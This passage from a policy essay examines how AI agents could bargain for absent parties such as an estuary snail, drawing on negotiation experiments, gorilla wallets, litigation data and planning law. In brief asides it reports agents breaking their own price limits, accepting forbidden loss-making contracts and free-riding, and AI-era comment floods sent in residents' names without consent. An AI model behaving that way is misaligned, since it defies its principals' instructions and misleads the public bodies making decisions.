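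The company's agent is also easier to instruct. Shahidi and colleagues compare selling a house with buying one. A seller mostly cares about price and speed, but a buyer may care about dozens of things, from the commute to the local schools, and small errors in describing them can add up. The port company is like the seller because its agent can aim for a low price and an early permit. The trust cares about snails, silt, birds, floods and what future trustees may discover, so its agent has far more ways to misunderstand its instructions.

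Cheap agents also make it easier to hide who is bargaining. Shahidi and colleagues note that Disney bought land for Walt Disney World anonymously so that sellers would not raise their prices. The port company could likewise buy access rights around the estuary through twenty apparently unrelated agents, and the trust might not notice a plan for a quay until the last purchase. A public register of whom each agent represents would help, though it would reduce some legitimate privacy. The trust should also bring its own agent to any negotiation. Shahidi and colleagues warn that an agent supplied by the platform hosting the deal may steer its users towards whatever benefits the platform.

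### Equal budgets and public missions

*Virtual Agent Economies* addresses the lack of money more directly. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that each user could receive the same amount of a special currency, which their AI agent would use to bid for shared resources. The idea comes from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who considered an auction fair if nobody would prefer someone else's purchases and leftover money to their own.

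This test would not register a snail's loss, because a snail can't feel envy. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that the auction assumes everyone is actively represented, and that people without agents would need some other mechanism. A government could give the trust a share on the snail's behalf, but equality doesn't determine how large that share should be. In a town of 10,000 people, a trust that received one resident's share would control about 0.01 percent of the currency. If it received a share for everyone who will be born there in the next two centuries, it could outbid all the living residents together.

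Tomašev and colleagues also discuss "mission economies", where a public body chooses a goal and designs a market that rewards progress towards it. A council might pay for every additional hectare of healthy saltmarsh and let AI agents compete to find the cheapest land, seed and labour. This suits absent parties better than an auction because the public body decides what they need and pays for it, so they don't have to report preferences or hold money.

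The approach therefore depends on choosing the right goal. Tomašev and colleagues cite critics who say that missions oversimplify problems, favour particular industries and can damage one public aim while serving another. For example, an agent paid per hectare of saltmarsh might plant it on the mud where the snails live. Tomašev and colleagues also concede that in many areas the approach has yet to produce results, even with people in charge.

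### A wallet for a gorilla

Other projects give the money to the animal itself. Ledgard and Meijaard (2021) proposed digital wallets for wild orangutans. A representative would use the money to pay people to watch over the orangutans or leave their trees alone. They suggested $1 a day per orangutan, compared with the $1.30 already being spent on conservation. Much of the money would go to nearby farmers, to pay them for collecting data or compensate them for damaged crops.

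Jonathan Ledgard's company, Tehanu, has tried this "interspecies money" in Rwanda. According to *Interspecies money is here* (Gilman and Rusagara, Brookings, 2024), a family of mountain gorillas in Volcanoes National Park received a digital identity and a wallet in August 2024. Tehanu acted as trustee, used AI to help work out what the gorillas needed and paid local people by mobile phone. Gilman and Rusagara want to extend the idea to 100 species by 2030. They admit that it still needs ways to prevent theft, settle ownership disputes, select trustees and make sure they act responsibly.

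The gorillas own the wallet only in name. Tehanu built the system that decides what they want and also controlled the spending, so no separate body could tell Tehanu it was wrong. The money came from existing conservation funds, according to ExplorersWeb's *Startup Uses AI to Give Animals Bank Accounts*, so the wallet changed who directed the spending without necessarily adding to it. Adastra's *Gorillas with Digital Wallets* (2025) suggests that the wallets could in future receive small payments from companies and institutions that affect nature. Companies could decide how much to pay for their own damage if these payments were voluntary, while compulsory payments would be a tax that the government sends to the wallets.

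Adastra, Tehanu's technology partner, reports that the pilot covered 19 gorillas and that the AI ranked their needs after analysing hundreds of scientific papers and field data. Adastra claims that the AI identified the gorillas' true priorities more accurately than scientists did because it lacked human bias. The company doesn't explain how anyone determined those true priorities, which the comparison requires. The AI also learned from scientists' papers, so it may share their biases.

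The published results mainly concern the payments. *Money as Memory* (2025), the announcement of a talk by Ledgard, says the pilot showed that gorilla-linked wallets can make payments in line with interests inferred by AI. That is a real technical result, but none of these accounts reports an effect on the gorillas' health, safety or numbers. Three gorillas were born during the study, but mountain gorillas were already increasing. Conservation Evidence reports growth of 4.1 percent a year between 1967 and 2008 in groups that received regular visits, alongside ten other conservation measures. People near the park also already had a financial reason to protect the gorillas. Rwanda began giving nearby villages 5 percent of the park's tourism income in 2005 and later raised the share to 10 percent, according to South China Morning Post's *How a community approach to gorilla conservation benefits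 apes and humans*.

Small payments may also be unable to buy what the gorillas need most. The African Wildlife Foundation (AWF 2024) identifies limited space as the new challenge. Gorilla families now often leave the park and enter settlements, where they risk disease and conflict with people. Farms there average less than 0.15 hectares, too little to feed a family. At the $1 a day proposed for orangutans, 19 gorillas would have about $7,000 a year in total. That could pay for removing snares, but it would not buy much land from farmers who already have too little.

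A better test would be to give some gorilla families wallets and have park staff spend the same amount on others in the usual way. Researchers could then compare snares, illness and injuries over several years. If the budgets weren't equal, any improvement might be due to the extra money rather than the wallets.

### When a price is the wrong instrument

A price can weaken a sense of obligation. In a 2000 study by Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini, Israeli day-care centres began fining parents who collected their children late. Late collections roughly doubled and stayed high after the centres dropped the fine. Parents seem to have treated the fine as a fee for extra care. A port company that pays for each tonne of silt might similarly stop seeing the silt as something to avoid. The fine was small, though, and a large enough one would presumably have reduced lateness.

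It can be hard to know what is large enough. In 1974 Martin Weitzman compared setting a price for pollution with setting a limit on its amount. A price keeps the cost of compliance predictable but leaves the amount of damage uncertain, while a limit does the reverse. Limits are therefore better when a little more damage could be disastrous. This is another reason for the trust to put a limit on lost mud but only a price on noise, since a mistake in the price of noise is easy to correct.

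People may also disagree about the damage until it happens. *The Quiet Hand of Regulation* (Andrei and Garlappi, 2025) proposes payments that depend on later results. Each company would pay or receive money based on how its actions compared with the market average, at a rate linked to an outcome everyone can observe. Ports that dredged more than average could pay more if fish stocks along the coast later fell. No one would have to agree on the damage in advance, and a company confident that its dredging was harmless would expect to pay little. But because the payments depend on damage that has already happened, the last one for the snail would come after it was extinct.

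In 1972 the legal scholars Guido Calabresi and Douglas Melamed distinguished three ways for the law to protect an entitlement. Under a property rule, nobody can take it without the owner's consent. Under a liability rule, anyone can take it by paying compensation that a court sets. If the entitlement is inalienable, the owner can't sell it at any price, just as citizens can't sell their votes. A property rule works well for the oyster farmer, who knows what the oysters are worth and bears the loss if he sells too cheaply. The snail's trustees would be selling somebody else's survival, so an inalienable entitlement would suit the snail better.

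Krier's framework allows this, because the state already decides which acts agents may not trade in. His examples are threats to whole societies, but a legislature could add extinctions and let agents bargain over noise, access and dredging dates. It should forbid the extinction rather than the sale of a particular mudflat, so that if surveyors later found healthy colonies of the snail in ten other estuaries, the trust could sell part of its mud and spend the money on protecting those colonies.

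## How much does the side with the more capable agent gain?

Even if the law forbade the snail's extinction, the trust would still have to bargain with the port company over noise, access and dredging dates. The company could probably afford a better AI model than the trust could. The capability gap is the difference in skill between the two sides' models, and several experiments have measured how much the weaker side loses because of it.

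### Four markets in one office

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes the most realistic experiment, a market in which 69 of the company's employees in San Francisco traded their own belongings through AI agents. In December 2025 Claude, Anthropic's AI model, interviewed each of them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, and at what prices. Each person's answers became their agent's instructions, and each agent had $100 to spend. For a week the agents posted offers, haggled and closed deals in a chat channel, and nobody could intervene.

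Anthropic ran four versions of the market in parallel, with the same people and goods. In two, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest. Only one of the all-Opus markets led to real exchanges, and nobody learned which one until after a survey. It produced 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total.

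In the mixed markets, people represented by Opus closed about two more deals each than people represented by Haiku. For the same item, Opus sellers got $2.68 more on average and Opus buyers paid $2.45 less. The median price was $12 and the mean about $20, so each advantage was roughly an eighth of the mean price. The same person sold a broken folding bike to the same buyer for $65 when represented by Opus and $38 when represented by Haiku. Anthropic warns that the price effects may be overstated, because they cover only completed deals and Opus may have been better at finding promising ones.

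Some employees told their agents to bargain hard. This had no significant effect on what they paid as buyers, and they got more as sellers mainly because they had initially asked for more. Trustees with a weak model probably couldn't make up for its weakness by telling it to bargain hard.

The experiment took place inside one company, which sells both models. The participants were volunteers dealing with colleagues, and they were spending the company's money on things they did not need. A port company with £50 million at stake would put far more effort into its agent's instructions, and the trust's officers would check any agreement before signing it. The experiment shows that a capability gap can move prices, but the one-eighth difference it found is not a reliable estimate of what would happen in the estuary negotiation.

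### A loss that nobody noticed

The participants also rated the fairness of individual deals from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other), with 4 being balanced. The average was 4.05 for deals by Opus and 4.06 for deals by Haiku. Twenty-eight people had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other. When they saw the results side by side, 17 ranked the Opus results higher and 11 ranked the Haiku results higher, a split that could easily be due to chance.

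Anthropic suggests that people with weaker agents may not realise they are worse off, but they may instead have noticed and not cared. The average participant took part in about five deals, so the weaker model cost them perhaps $14, and they may have cared more about which books or snowboard they got.

A company would care if its agent paid an eighth too much for everything, and would eventually see the loss in its accounts. The trustees may think a bad deal is fair, as the employees did, and the future generations and nature that bear the loss can't correct them.

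The trust, which might sign one or two deals a year, would also struggle to detect the loss from its own records. If the prices of comparable deals have a standard deviation of half their average, and a weak agent gets 13 percent less, then by a common rule of thumb the trust would need about 240 deals by each kind of agent to have a good chance of detecting the difference.

Anthropic needed far fewer because it could sell the same bike several times. Before signing anything, the trust could do something similar by having several models negotiate the same case against a simulated port company. If a stronger model regularly got better terms, the officers would have a reason to reopen the talks. But the simulation would depend on a guess about what the company would accept, which is what the company tries hardest to hide.

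### Holding out

Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in an earlier experiment with older models, *The Automated but Risky Game*, in which AI agents haggled over electronics, vehicles and houses. They compared negotiations between two copies of DeepSeek-R1, a strong model at the time, with negotiations in which a weaker model replaced one copy. Weaker buyers paid up to about 2 percent more, while weaker sellers took in 9.5 percent less on average and 14 percent less in the worst case.

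These figures understate the damage to a seller, because they describe the price, and the seller's costs don't fall with it. If goods cost the seller $80 and sell for $100, a 9.5 percent price cut reduces the profit from $20 to $10.50. However, the worst result came from GPT-3.5, a 2022 model that no serious company would now choose for this work.

*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) gives a better idea of how a stronger model gets its advantage. It reports on 9,840 negotiations between agents based on nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. In each one, a seller who can make a product for $30 a unit bargains with a buyer who can resell it for $60. They have ten rounds to agree on a quantity and a total payment, and both get nothing if they fail. Only the buyer knows whether demand is high or low.

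Liang and Xu paired OpenAI's GPT-5.2 with the weaker GPT-5-mini. When GPT-5.2 was the seller, the buyer got 35 percent of the joint gain, the total benefit the deal created for both sides. When the models swapped roles, the buyer got 52 percent. GPT-5.2 earned $931 on average as the seller, compared with $680 for GPT-5-mini. It did so by holding out longer before agreeing, for 2.46 rounds on average instead of 2.03.

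Patience had an even larger effect than swapping the models. Each agent's instructions set a discount rate for later gains, from 10 percent a round for the most patient agents to 60 percent for the least patient. In negotiations between the two OpenAI models, buyers got about 67 percent of the gain when they were the patient side and about 26 percent when the seller was. The difference was about 40 percentage points, compared with 17 for swapping the models.

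When each model negotiated with a copy of itself, all the factors in the calculation together explained only about 15 percent of the variation in how the two sides split the gain. Patience accounted for 90 percent of that explained variation, and capability for 8 percent. The calculation left out which company had made the model, although this mattered a good deal and its effect did not always match the model's capability. For example, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, a highly capable model, kept only 27 percent of the gain when it sold to the strongest models from OpenAI and Google.

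A public body can easily instruct its agent to be patient, but it also needs to be able to withstand the delay. The trust can hold out if the port company needs its consent to dredge, because each month of talks then costs the company money. But if the company may dredge during the talks, a patient agent only gives it more time to do so.

Anthropic's finding that instructions to bargain hard achieved little does not necessarily contradict the importance of patience, because the instructions differed. Anthropic's participants asked for a style of bargaining, while Liang and Xu told both agents exactly how much each would lose from delay. Holding out also works less well in a market where the other side can turn to another seller.

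When Liang and Xu had GPT-5.2 reason for longer, it reached agreement faster, but the buyer's share stayed about the same. A port company may therefore gain by choosing a better model, but not necessarily by having the same model reason for longer.

### Knowing what the other side wants

Even the best models have some weaknesses in negotiation. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate*, tested 13 models on price negotiations against a simulated opponent with fixed rules, so any difference in results came from the model being tested. Almost all of the models closed nearly every possible deal, but they differed in how much of the available gain they got. Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro closed 99.9 percent of the possible deals and got 52 percent of the gain, while Claude Opus 4.6 closed 99.3 percent and got 69 percent. A council that judged a public agent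 by how many agreements it reached would see almost no difference between these two models.

All 13 models did worse when the opponent's language gave more clues to its attitude. They conceded too much to a friendly opponent and reacted badly to pressure. This is another reason for the trust to have a separate model judge the company's offers without seeing its letters.

In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026), two agents negotiated ten terms of a car sale, including price, delivery, colour and warranty. In some trials an agent received a ranked list of the other's priorities. Its written reasoning showed that it understood the list, but it didn't get a better deal. A seller that knew the buyer's priorities mostly used the information to please the buyer. Giving the seller this information raised the buyer's average score from 0.65 to 0.72 and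 lowered the seller's from 0.45 to 0.40, on a scale where 0 is the point of walking away and 1 is the ideal outcome.

The final price depended much more on the first price offered than on how much either side cared about price. Cosentino and colleagues then made both agents write down what they would give up and what they wanted in return before each offer. Among informed agents, this raised the share of failed negotiations from 13 to 20 percent without making the agreements more efficient. They ran these tests on Qwen3-235B and repeated them on DeepSeek-R1. Both models are from 2025, so newer ones may do better.

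If the trust's agent has the same weakness, giving it a full account of the port's business plans could make it more accommodating. It would be safer for the officers to set the opening demand themselves and send it before the company names a figure. The company's agent may also have this weakness, which would limit how much the company can gain from a more capable agent for now. The capability gap would widen sharply if the next generation of models learned to use such information and only the company had one of those models.

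A generous limit can also weaken an agent's bargaining position. Zhu and colleagues gave buyers different budgets for the same goods and told them all to get the lowest price. The buyers with the largest budgets got discounts that were nearly nine percentage points smaller. Similarly, an agent that knows it is allowed to give up ten hectares of mud might offer all ten. The trust could give the negotiating agent a stricter target and use a separate check to enforce the real limit.

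### What a public body could get

A public body might prefer an open model, which anyone can download and run on their own computers, because the supplier can't withdraw it. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated in October 2025 that the best open models were on average about three months behind the best closed ones on a broad index of capabilities.

In negotiation the difference may be even smaller. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, the open model GLM-5.1 got 68.6 percent of the available gain, compared with 69.4 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. Gemma-4-31B-IT, an open model small enough to run on a single powerful computer, got 64 percent and beat GPT-5.5. However, GLM-5.1 broke a rule, such as its own price limit, in 1.3 percent of episodes, while Claude never did. GLM-5.1 never made a deal when no acceptable one existed, but the trust would still want software to check every offer before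 it was sent.

A small trust may have to wait for the newest closed models, because developers sometimes admit selected customers first. OpenAI kept a waiting list for GPT-3 from June 2020 until November 2021.

Procurement adds to the delay. According to the European Court of Auditors, the average public procurement procedure in the European Union took about 96 days in 2021, up from about 63 in 2011. A large agency usually has to invite bids, though a small trust could just take out a subscription.

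To see how these delays add up, suppose an agency chooses an open model that is three months behind the best, takes three months to buy the system around it and tests it for another three. The model will be nine months behind when the agency starts using it. If the agency uses it for two years, the model will be 33 months behind at the end and 21 months behind on average. Only three of those 21 months come from choosing an open model. Replacing the model every six months would reduce the average to 12 months but make it harder to keep the agent's behaviour consistent.

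How much a side would lose by being 21 months behind is hard to say, since newer models don't always bargain better. Claude Opus 4.7 did slightly worse than Opus 4.6 in the tests by Zhang and colleagues. But some older models bargain badly. GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, got only 19 percent of the available gain, less than a mechanical rule that moved 1 percent closer to its limit with each offer. Liang and Xu found that GPT-4o-mini also agreed to contracts that lost money for one side in 36 percent of negotiations, although it was instructed to reject them. The strongest model from each provider never did this when negotiating with a copy of itself.

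GPT-4o-mini and the other model that often made this mistake were the only two of the nine that didn't reason through a problem before answering. A public body, or a government that subsidised basic agents as Krier proposes, should therefore first make sure its model is above this threshold. Matching the company's latest model seems less urgent, at least while the remaining differences mostly affect how the two sides divide a gain.

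### Five agents and a lake

Unlike agents negotiating a price, agents that share a natural resource can destroy it. In *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024), Giorgio Piatti and colleagues built a simulation called GovSim to test this. In one version, five AI agents fish a lake that holds up to 100 tonnes of fish. Each month they decide how much to catch, and then talk. If fewer than five tonnes are left, the stock collapses. Otherwise it doubles, up to the lake's capacity.

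Together the agents can take 50 tonnes of fish a month, or ten each, indefinitely. If each takes 12 instead, 40 tonnes remain after the first month and grow back to 80. After the second month 20 remain and grow to 40. That is less than the 60 tonnes they have been taking, so they empty the lake in the third month.

Of the 15 models that Piatti and colleagues tested, only the most capable ever made the shared resource last a full year, and even the best did so in fewer than 54 percent of runs. The agents did better when they could talk to each other, and when their instructions made them consider what would happen if everyone acted as they did. The weaker models seemed unable to work out how the amount they took would affect the group in the long term.

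Greater capability may not always help, though. In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), David Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues had AI agents play a game in which everyone gains if all contribute to a common fund, but each agent gains more by letting the others contribute. OpenAI's o1 reasoning models cooperated less than some models that didn't reason before answering. A skill that protects an agent from a bad contract may also help it see that free-riding is profitable. The models in both experiments are now old, and current ones may behave differently.

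None of the five agents at the lake acted for the fish or for the people who would want to catch them later. Their only reason to protect the stock was their own catch next month, and a port company doesn't have even that reason to protect the snails.

### How a veto limits the effect of skill

Each side in a negotiation has a fallback, which is what it gets if there is no deal. The fallbacks set the range of possible agreements, and skill mainly determines where in that range the two sides end up:

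payment = lowest acceptable payment + skill share × (highest possible payment − lowest acceptable payment)

In the earlier case, the quay is worth £80 million to the port company, and the trust values the mud beneath it at £60 million. With a veto, the trust would receive between £60 million and £80 million. If it can only object, the company can build anyway, and might pay at most £1 million to avoid the trouble of an objection. For the skill share, the table uses the share of the gain that buyers got with two OpenAI models, which was 35 percent with the weaker model and 52 percent with the stronger one.

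| The trust's power | Payment with the weaker agent | Payment with the stronger agent |
|---|---|---|
| It can veto the quay | £67.0 million | £70.4 million |
| It can only object | £0.35 million | £0.52 million |

If the trust has a veto, using the better model gains it £3.4 million. The veto itself is worth more than £66 million, whichever model the trust uses. Without it, even a brilliant adviser could not stop the company from building the quay and burying £60 million worth of mud. If the snail's last habitat is at stake and the trust will not sell at any price, its agent needs hardly any bargaining skill because it only has to refuse, but it must do so every time the company applies.

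This is reasoning from bargaining theory, not an experimental result. In the experiments by Liang and Xu and by Zhang and colleagues, each side got nothing if they failed to reach a deal, so neither experiment shows what an agent does with a strong fallback.

The closest evidence is discouraging. *LLM Rationalis?* (Shah, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) simulated the sale of a house for which the seller would accept as little as $225,000 and the buyer would pay up to $235,000. The study told the agents which side had a good alternative and which was short of time. With GPT-4.1-mini, the median price was $232,500 whether the seller's position was strong or weak. With o4-mini, the seller got $226,300 from a strong position and $235,000 from a weak one, although a stronger position should bring a higher price. These were small models from 2025, and the study changed the alternatives and the time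 pressure together, so their separate effects are unknown.

The newer models in Liang and Xu's experiment responded to their bargaining position, but less than theory predicted. Patient AI buyers got 71 percent of the gain on average, compared with a predicted 91 percent, and impatient ones got 40 percent, compared with a predicted 13. Both results were closer to an even split than theory predicted. This tendency would help a trust in a weak bargaining position, but it is dangerous in an agent that is supposed to refuse inadequate offers. The veto should therefore not depend on the agent. An officer, or a simple program that compares the hectares in an agreement with the mandate, could reject anything below the limit whatever the agent recommends.

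A capable opponent could also bypass the agent and persuade the trustees to accept less for the mud, which would weaken the veto's protection. A limit that the trustees can't change during a negotiation would help prevent this.

An experiment could test the whole argument by giving a strong company agent the same estuary dispute many times. The public agent would be weak in half of the trials and strong in the other half. Within each half, it would sometimes have a veto and sometimes only a right to object before an independent panel decided. The experimenters would count the hectares of mud that survived. If the argument is right, a weak agent with a veto should save more mud than a strong agent without one. If weak agents sign the mud away despite their veto, further trials could test whether an automatic check on every agreement is enough to stop them. Researchers could do the same at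 Piatti's lake by adding a sixth agent that catches nothing and can either plead for the fish or close the fishery for a month.

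## How much does speed matter when a loss cannot be undone?

Replying to a letter within the hour gains the port company little if the council takes two months to decide. Speed is more dangerous when it lets the company apply more often. Each refusal protects the mud only until the next application, and a single approval destroys it for good, so even a trust with a veto has to use it correctly every time.

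### The half-life of a protection

A challenge is any attempt to remove the mud's protection, such as a planning application, an appeal or a request to change the trust's mandate. If each challenge succeeds with probability p and n challenges arrive each year, the chance that the protection survives for t years is:

survival = (1 − p)^(n × t)

The half-life is the time it takes for this chance to fall to one half. If p is 2 percent, that happens after about 34 challenges, so the half-life is about 6.9 years at five challenges a year and about eight months at fifty. If the council made only one decision a year, with the same 2 percent chance of going wrong, the half-life would be about 34 years. These figures are illustrative, and the formula assumes that the challenges are independent.

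| Challenges a year | Half-life if p is 2% | Half-life if p is 1% | Half-life if p is 0.2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34 years | 69 years | 346 years |
| 5 | 6.9 years | 14 years | 69 years |
| 50 | 8 months | 17 months | 6.9 years |

To offset ten times as many challenges, the trust would have to make each one about ten times less likely to succeed. For the trust to have a 90 percent chance of lasting a century against five challenges a year, each challenge could have only about a 1 in 4,700 chance of succeeding. It would be unwise to expect any planning committee to be that reliable, so the trust also needs a way to limit the number of challenges.

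### When one case affects the next

More challenges can also mean that the trust answers each one less well. If its officers have 500 hours a year for casework, they can spend 100 hours on each of five challenges but only ten on each of fifty. If the rush raised p from 2 to 4 percent, the half-life at fifty challenges would fall from eight months to four. An AI system that read every filing might instead lower p to 1 percent. The half-life would then be 17 months, still only a fifth of the half-life with five challenges and no AI.

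Assuming that the council's decisions are independent may be too pessimistic. Suppose the council is equally likely to be firm or wavering. A firm council never approves the quay, while a wavering one has a 4 percent chance of approving each application. The first application then has a 2 percent chance of approval, as before. The simple formula puts the mud's chance of surviving 100 applications at 13 percent, but the true figure is 51 percent, because a firm council refuses every time. A clear precedent can make a council firm, as the court's ban on mining at Los Cedros did for Ecuador's officials.

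Precedent can also help the company. If another council approved a similar quay on a neighbouring estuary, and this raised p from 2 to 4 percent, the chance that the mud is destroyed would reach 50 percent after 17 challenges instead of 34. The company also learns from each refusal, because the council has to give reasons and an AI system can rewrite the application to meet them. Some of these revisions would make the quay less harmful, which is one reason not to forbid second attempts altogether.

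### Losses that people can repair

The calculation changes if people can restore what they lose. Suppose the estuary contains many plots of ordinary saltmarsh. Each year builders destroy a share λ (lambda) of the intact plots, and the trust restores a share r of the damaged ones. The intact share, x, stops changing when losses equal repairs:

λ × x = r × (1 − x), so x = r / (r + λ)

If the loss and restoration rates are both 2 percent, half of the marsh is intact in the long run. If faster applications raise the loss rate to 20 percent, the intact share falls to 9 percent. If restoration also becomes ten times faster, the two increases cancel out and the share returns to one half.

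Equal increases in speed don't cancel out for the snail. Nobody can restore an extinct species, so the restoration rate, r, is zero, and the long-run share is zero for any loss rate above zero. The trust can only postpone the loss or remove its cause. Even for ordinary marsh, equal access to AI may not produce equal speed. Software can shorten the paperwork for a restoration project, but the plants still take years to grow.

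### More lawsuits, with weaker arguments

It is unclear how often companies now reapply to build on the same protected site, or whether AI has changed this. American federal courts provide the closest evidence on n and p separately. In *The New Pro Se*, Cohen-Sasson (2026) analysed about 2.8 million civil cases, excluding prisoners' petitions. People without lawyers filed an average of 4,152 cases a quarter before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and 6,423 afterwards, an increase of 55 percent. Filings by people with lawyers fell slightly.

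Cohen-Sasson also used features of the writing to identify complaints that an AI system had probably drafted. Courts dismissed 61.1 percent of these complaints, compared with 53.6 percent of the others. They cited more legal authorities but were no more likely to win. The difference in dismissal rates is much too small to cancel the increase in volume. Even if courts had dismissed all the later cases at the higher rate and all the earlier ones at the lower rate, the number that escaped dismissal would have risen by about 30 percent.

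The timing alone doesn't prove that AI caused the increase. *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (Zhang, Esposito and Yang, 2026) uses prisoners as a comparison group, a sensible choice because they have little access to chatbots. By 2025 the share of cases with a self-represented party had risen 6.6 percentage points more among other litigants than among prisoners, or 5.7 points more after adjusting for earlier trends. All three researchers work for an AI company, but their court figures come from public records. A 55 percent increase in challenges would shorten the mud's half-life from 6.9 years to 4.4, which is serious, but the increase is far smaller than the tenfold one in the table.

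Under their model, cheaper drafting would probably multiply low-value challenges, because a person sues without a lawyer only if the chance of winning, multiplied by the value of the claim, exceeds the cost of drafting it. A 5 percent chance of £20,000 is worth £1,000, which justifies spending £200 on drafting but not £2,000. A 2 percent chance of a £50 million quay is worth £1 million, so the port company would apply even if the paperwork cost £300,000. Cheaper drafting would hardly affect that decision, but it would have more effect on small requests, such as an extra mooring or a longer dredging season, which can add up.

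### Drafting permits

AI has so far saved a modest amount of time in drafting the largest environmental documents. In the United States, a federal agency often has to prepare an environmental impact statement before it approves a major project. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's *PermitAI Public-Private Partnership Speeds Environmental Review Drafting Tasks* (2026) describes a test of AI agents on 102 drafting tasks from published statements. The laboratory designed the test with OpenAI. According to OpenAI, nineteen experts found that the agents could save one to five hours per subsection, or up to roughly 15 percent of drafting time.

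A team that drafts documents in 15 percent less time can produce about 18 percent more of them, but only if drafting is what limits its output. Surveys of birds or sediment take as long as before. But companies may gain more control over the documents. Mondaq's *Department Of The Interior Finalizes NEPA Procedures* reports that the Interior Department kept rules allowing applicants to prepare their own environmental reviews. A company's AI system could then draft the review that officials use to judge the company's own project.

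Decision-makers are speeding up too. Inside Housing's *Government unveils two new AI tools to help modernise England’s planning system* describes a prototype meant to cut the time for decisions on home extensions and similar projects from eight weeks to four. A company that reapplied immediately after each refusal could then apply thirteen times a year instead of about six. The prototype doesn't handle ports, and a planning officer has to approve every assessment. But a council that decides quickly without limiting repeat applications may unintentionally make protections less durable.

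### Comments and objections

Unlike a repeated application, a comment campaign tries to raise the chance of success in a single decision. *Southern California air board rejected pollution rules after flood of comments* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) quotes agency insiders who say that board members normally receive only a handful of comments on an item. More than 20,000 arrived before the vote on gas appliances. CiviClick's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, later said that AI had not written these letters, although the company uses AI elsewhere in its product. He said the campaign had contacted more than half a million people. That implies a response rate of about 4 percent, which is possible without invented senders, but some of the named senders denied writing.

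A similar campaign targeted rules in the San Francisco Bay Area that would eventually phase out gas water heaters in 2.8 million homes. *Investigate the AI campaigns flooding public agencies with fake comments* (2026), a Los Angeles Times opinion article by supporters of the rules, reports that ten residents said they had not sent the emails in their names. In *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI*, Green (2026) reports that a group opposing the rules claimed victory after regulators recommended a delay. Here a delay suited the commercial side because gas heaters stay on sale in the meantime.

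Residents can use the same tools to defend a place. Planning Portal's *AI Tools are assisting local planning objectors* (2025) reports that supporters think the tools make planning fairer for people without specialist knowledge. This matters because developers have always been able to hire consultants. But residents can overuse the tools. Longwall, in *How AI is slowing down the planning system*, describes one person who sent more than 500 emails about a housing scheme, apparently all written by AI. The emails included an error-filled 160-page critique of a 35-page transport statement. Another resident asked ChatGPT what else to add, and it listed possible objections the resident had not mentioned, including flood risk and heritage.

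Longwall says planning officers give a point the same weight whether they hear it once or dozens of times, but they still have to read and record every letter. Elected councillors may react differently. Duck warns developers that many objections can influence committee members even when the points are weak. The trust might therefore gain votes by sending a thousand letters, but this could also try the officers' patience and make other residents less likely to be heard.

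mySociety's *Responding to AI-driven demand on public systems* (2026) calls planning a zero-sum contest, in which one side's success is the other's failure and both have reason to send more. It expects this to raise everyone's costs and make the number of letters less useful as a sign of public feeling. Councils already have trouble keeping up. A council lawyers' representative quoted in Media Drum World's *AI clog* (2026) says that complaints once ran to about two pages and most are now around ten times longer, with no extra money to answer them.

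### Bars on refiling

The most direct way to lower n is to refuse to hear the same case again. English planning law already lets a council do this in some circumstances, such as when an application is substantially the same as one rejected on appeal within the previous two years and nothing important has changed. If every refusal stopped new attempts for two years, the mud would face at most one challenge every two years, and its half-life would be about 69 years.

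The company would try to show that its new application was different. It could move the quay fifty metres, change the number of berths or apply through another company, and an AI system could generate such variations with little effort. A bar based on the harm would be harder to avoid. The council could refuse to consider any scheme that would destroy the same ten hectares, whoever proposed it, unless an independent ecologist confirmed that new evidence had changed the case.

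Such a bar would also keep out some good projects. An improved design might have to wait two years because a poor one had failed, and a company might submit a bad scheme to block a rival. The council could reduce both problems by letting the ecologist admit designs that clearly did less damage.

Governments can limit defenders' attempts as well. In 2025 the British government announced plans to cut the number of court attempts allowed for hopeless legal challenges to major infrastructure from three to one. Such a limit would be hard to justify if developers could still reapply indefinitely.

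A project blocked in one forum may also win approval in another. In 1978 the US Supreme Court stopped the nearly finished Tellico Dam in Tennessee because it threatened the only known habitat of the snail darter, a small fish. In January 1979 a federal committee refused to exempt the dam. Congress then exempted it in a spending bill, which was enough to override both decisions, and the reservoir began to fill that November. The fish survived because biologists had moved some of them to other rivers and later found more populations, but the estuary trust could not count on similar luck with its snail.

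### Filing fees

A fee discourages an application only if it costs more than the attempt is worth. If an applicant has a 2 percent chance of winning a quay worth £50 million, the fee and paperwork together would have to cost more than £1 million. Few councils would charge that much, and a fee that high would exclude small firms with good projects. If the trust's defence cut the chance to 0.2 percent, anything over £100,000 would be enough, so fees work better alongside strong objections than in place of them.

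Fees on objections would mostly burden the trust and its neighbours, so the council could charge only applicants who submit a second, similar scheme. They would pay a large deposit with that scheme and get it back if an independent reviewer found a real change.

### Standstills and injunctions

A standstill gives people time to catch a mistake before the damage begins, though it doesn't reduce the number of challenges. In public procurement, for example, European Union law normally requires a public body to wait at least ten days between choosing a supplier and signing the contract, so that losing bidders can complain while the decision is still easy to change.

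On the estuary, the council would publish its approval with all the supporting documents, and the company would have to stay off the mud for six weeks. On the first day, the trust's AI system could compare the approved plans with the surveys and list any conflicts. An officer would then decide whether to go to court. If the trust sued, the standstill would continue until a judge decided whether work could start. Objectors in England already have six weeks to challenge a planning permission, but the developer can generally start building during that time.

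If this second check caught four out of five mistaken approvals, the effective p would fall from 2 percent to 0.4 percent. The half-life at five challenges a year would rise to about 35 years, roughly the same as with one decision a year and no second check. The gain would be smaller if the court relied on the same faulty survey as the council, because it would tend to repeat the council's mistakes.

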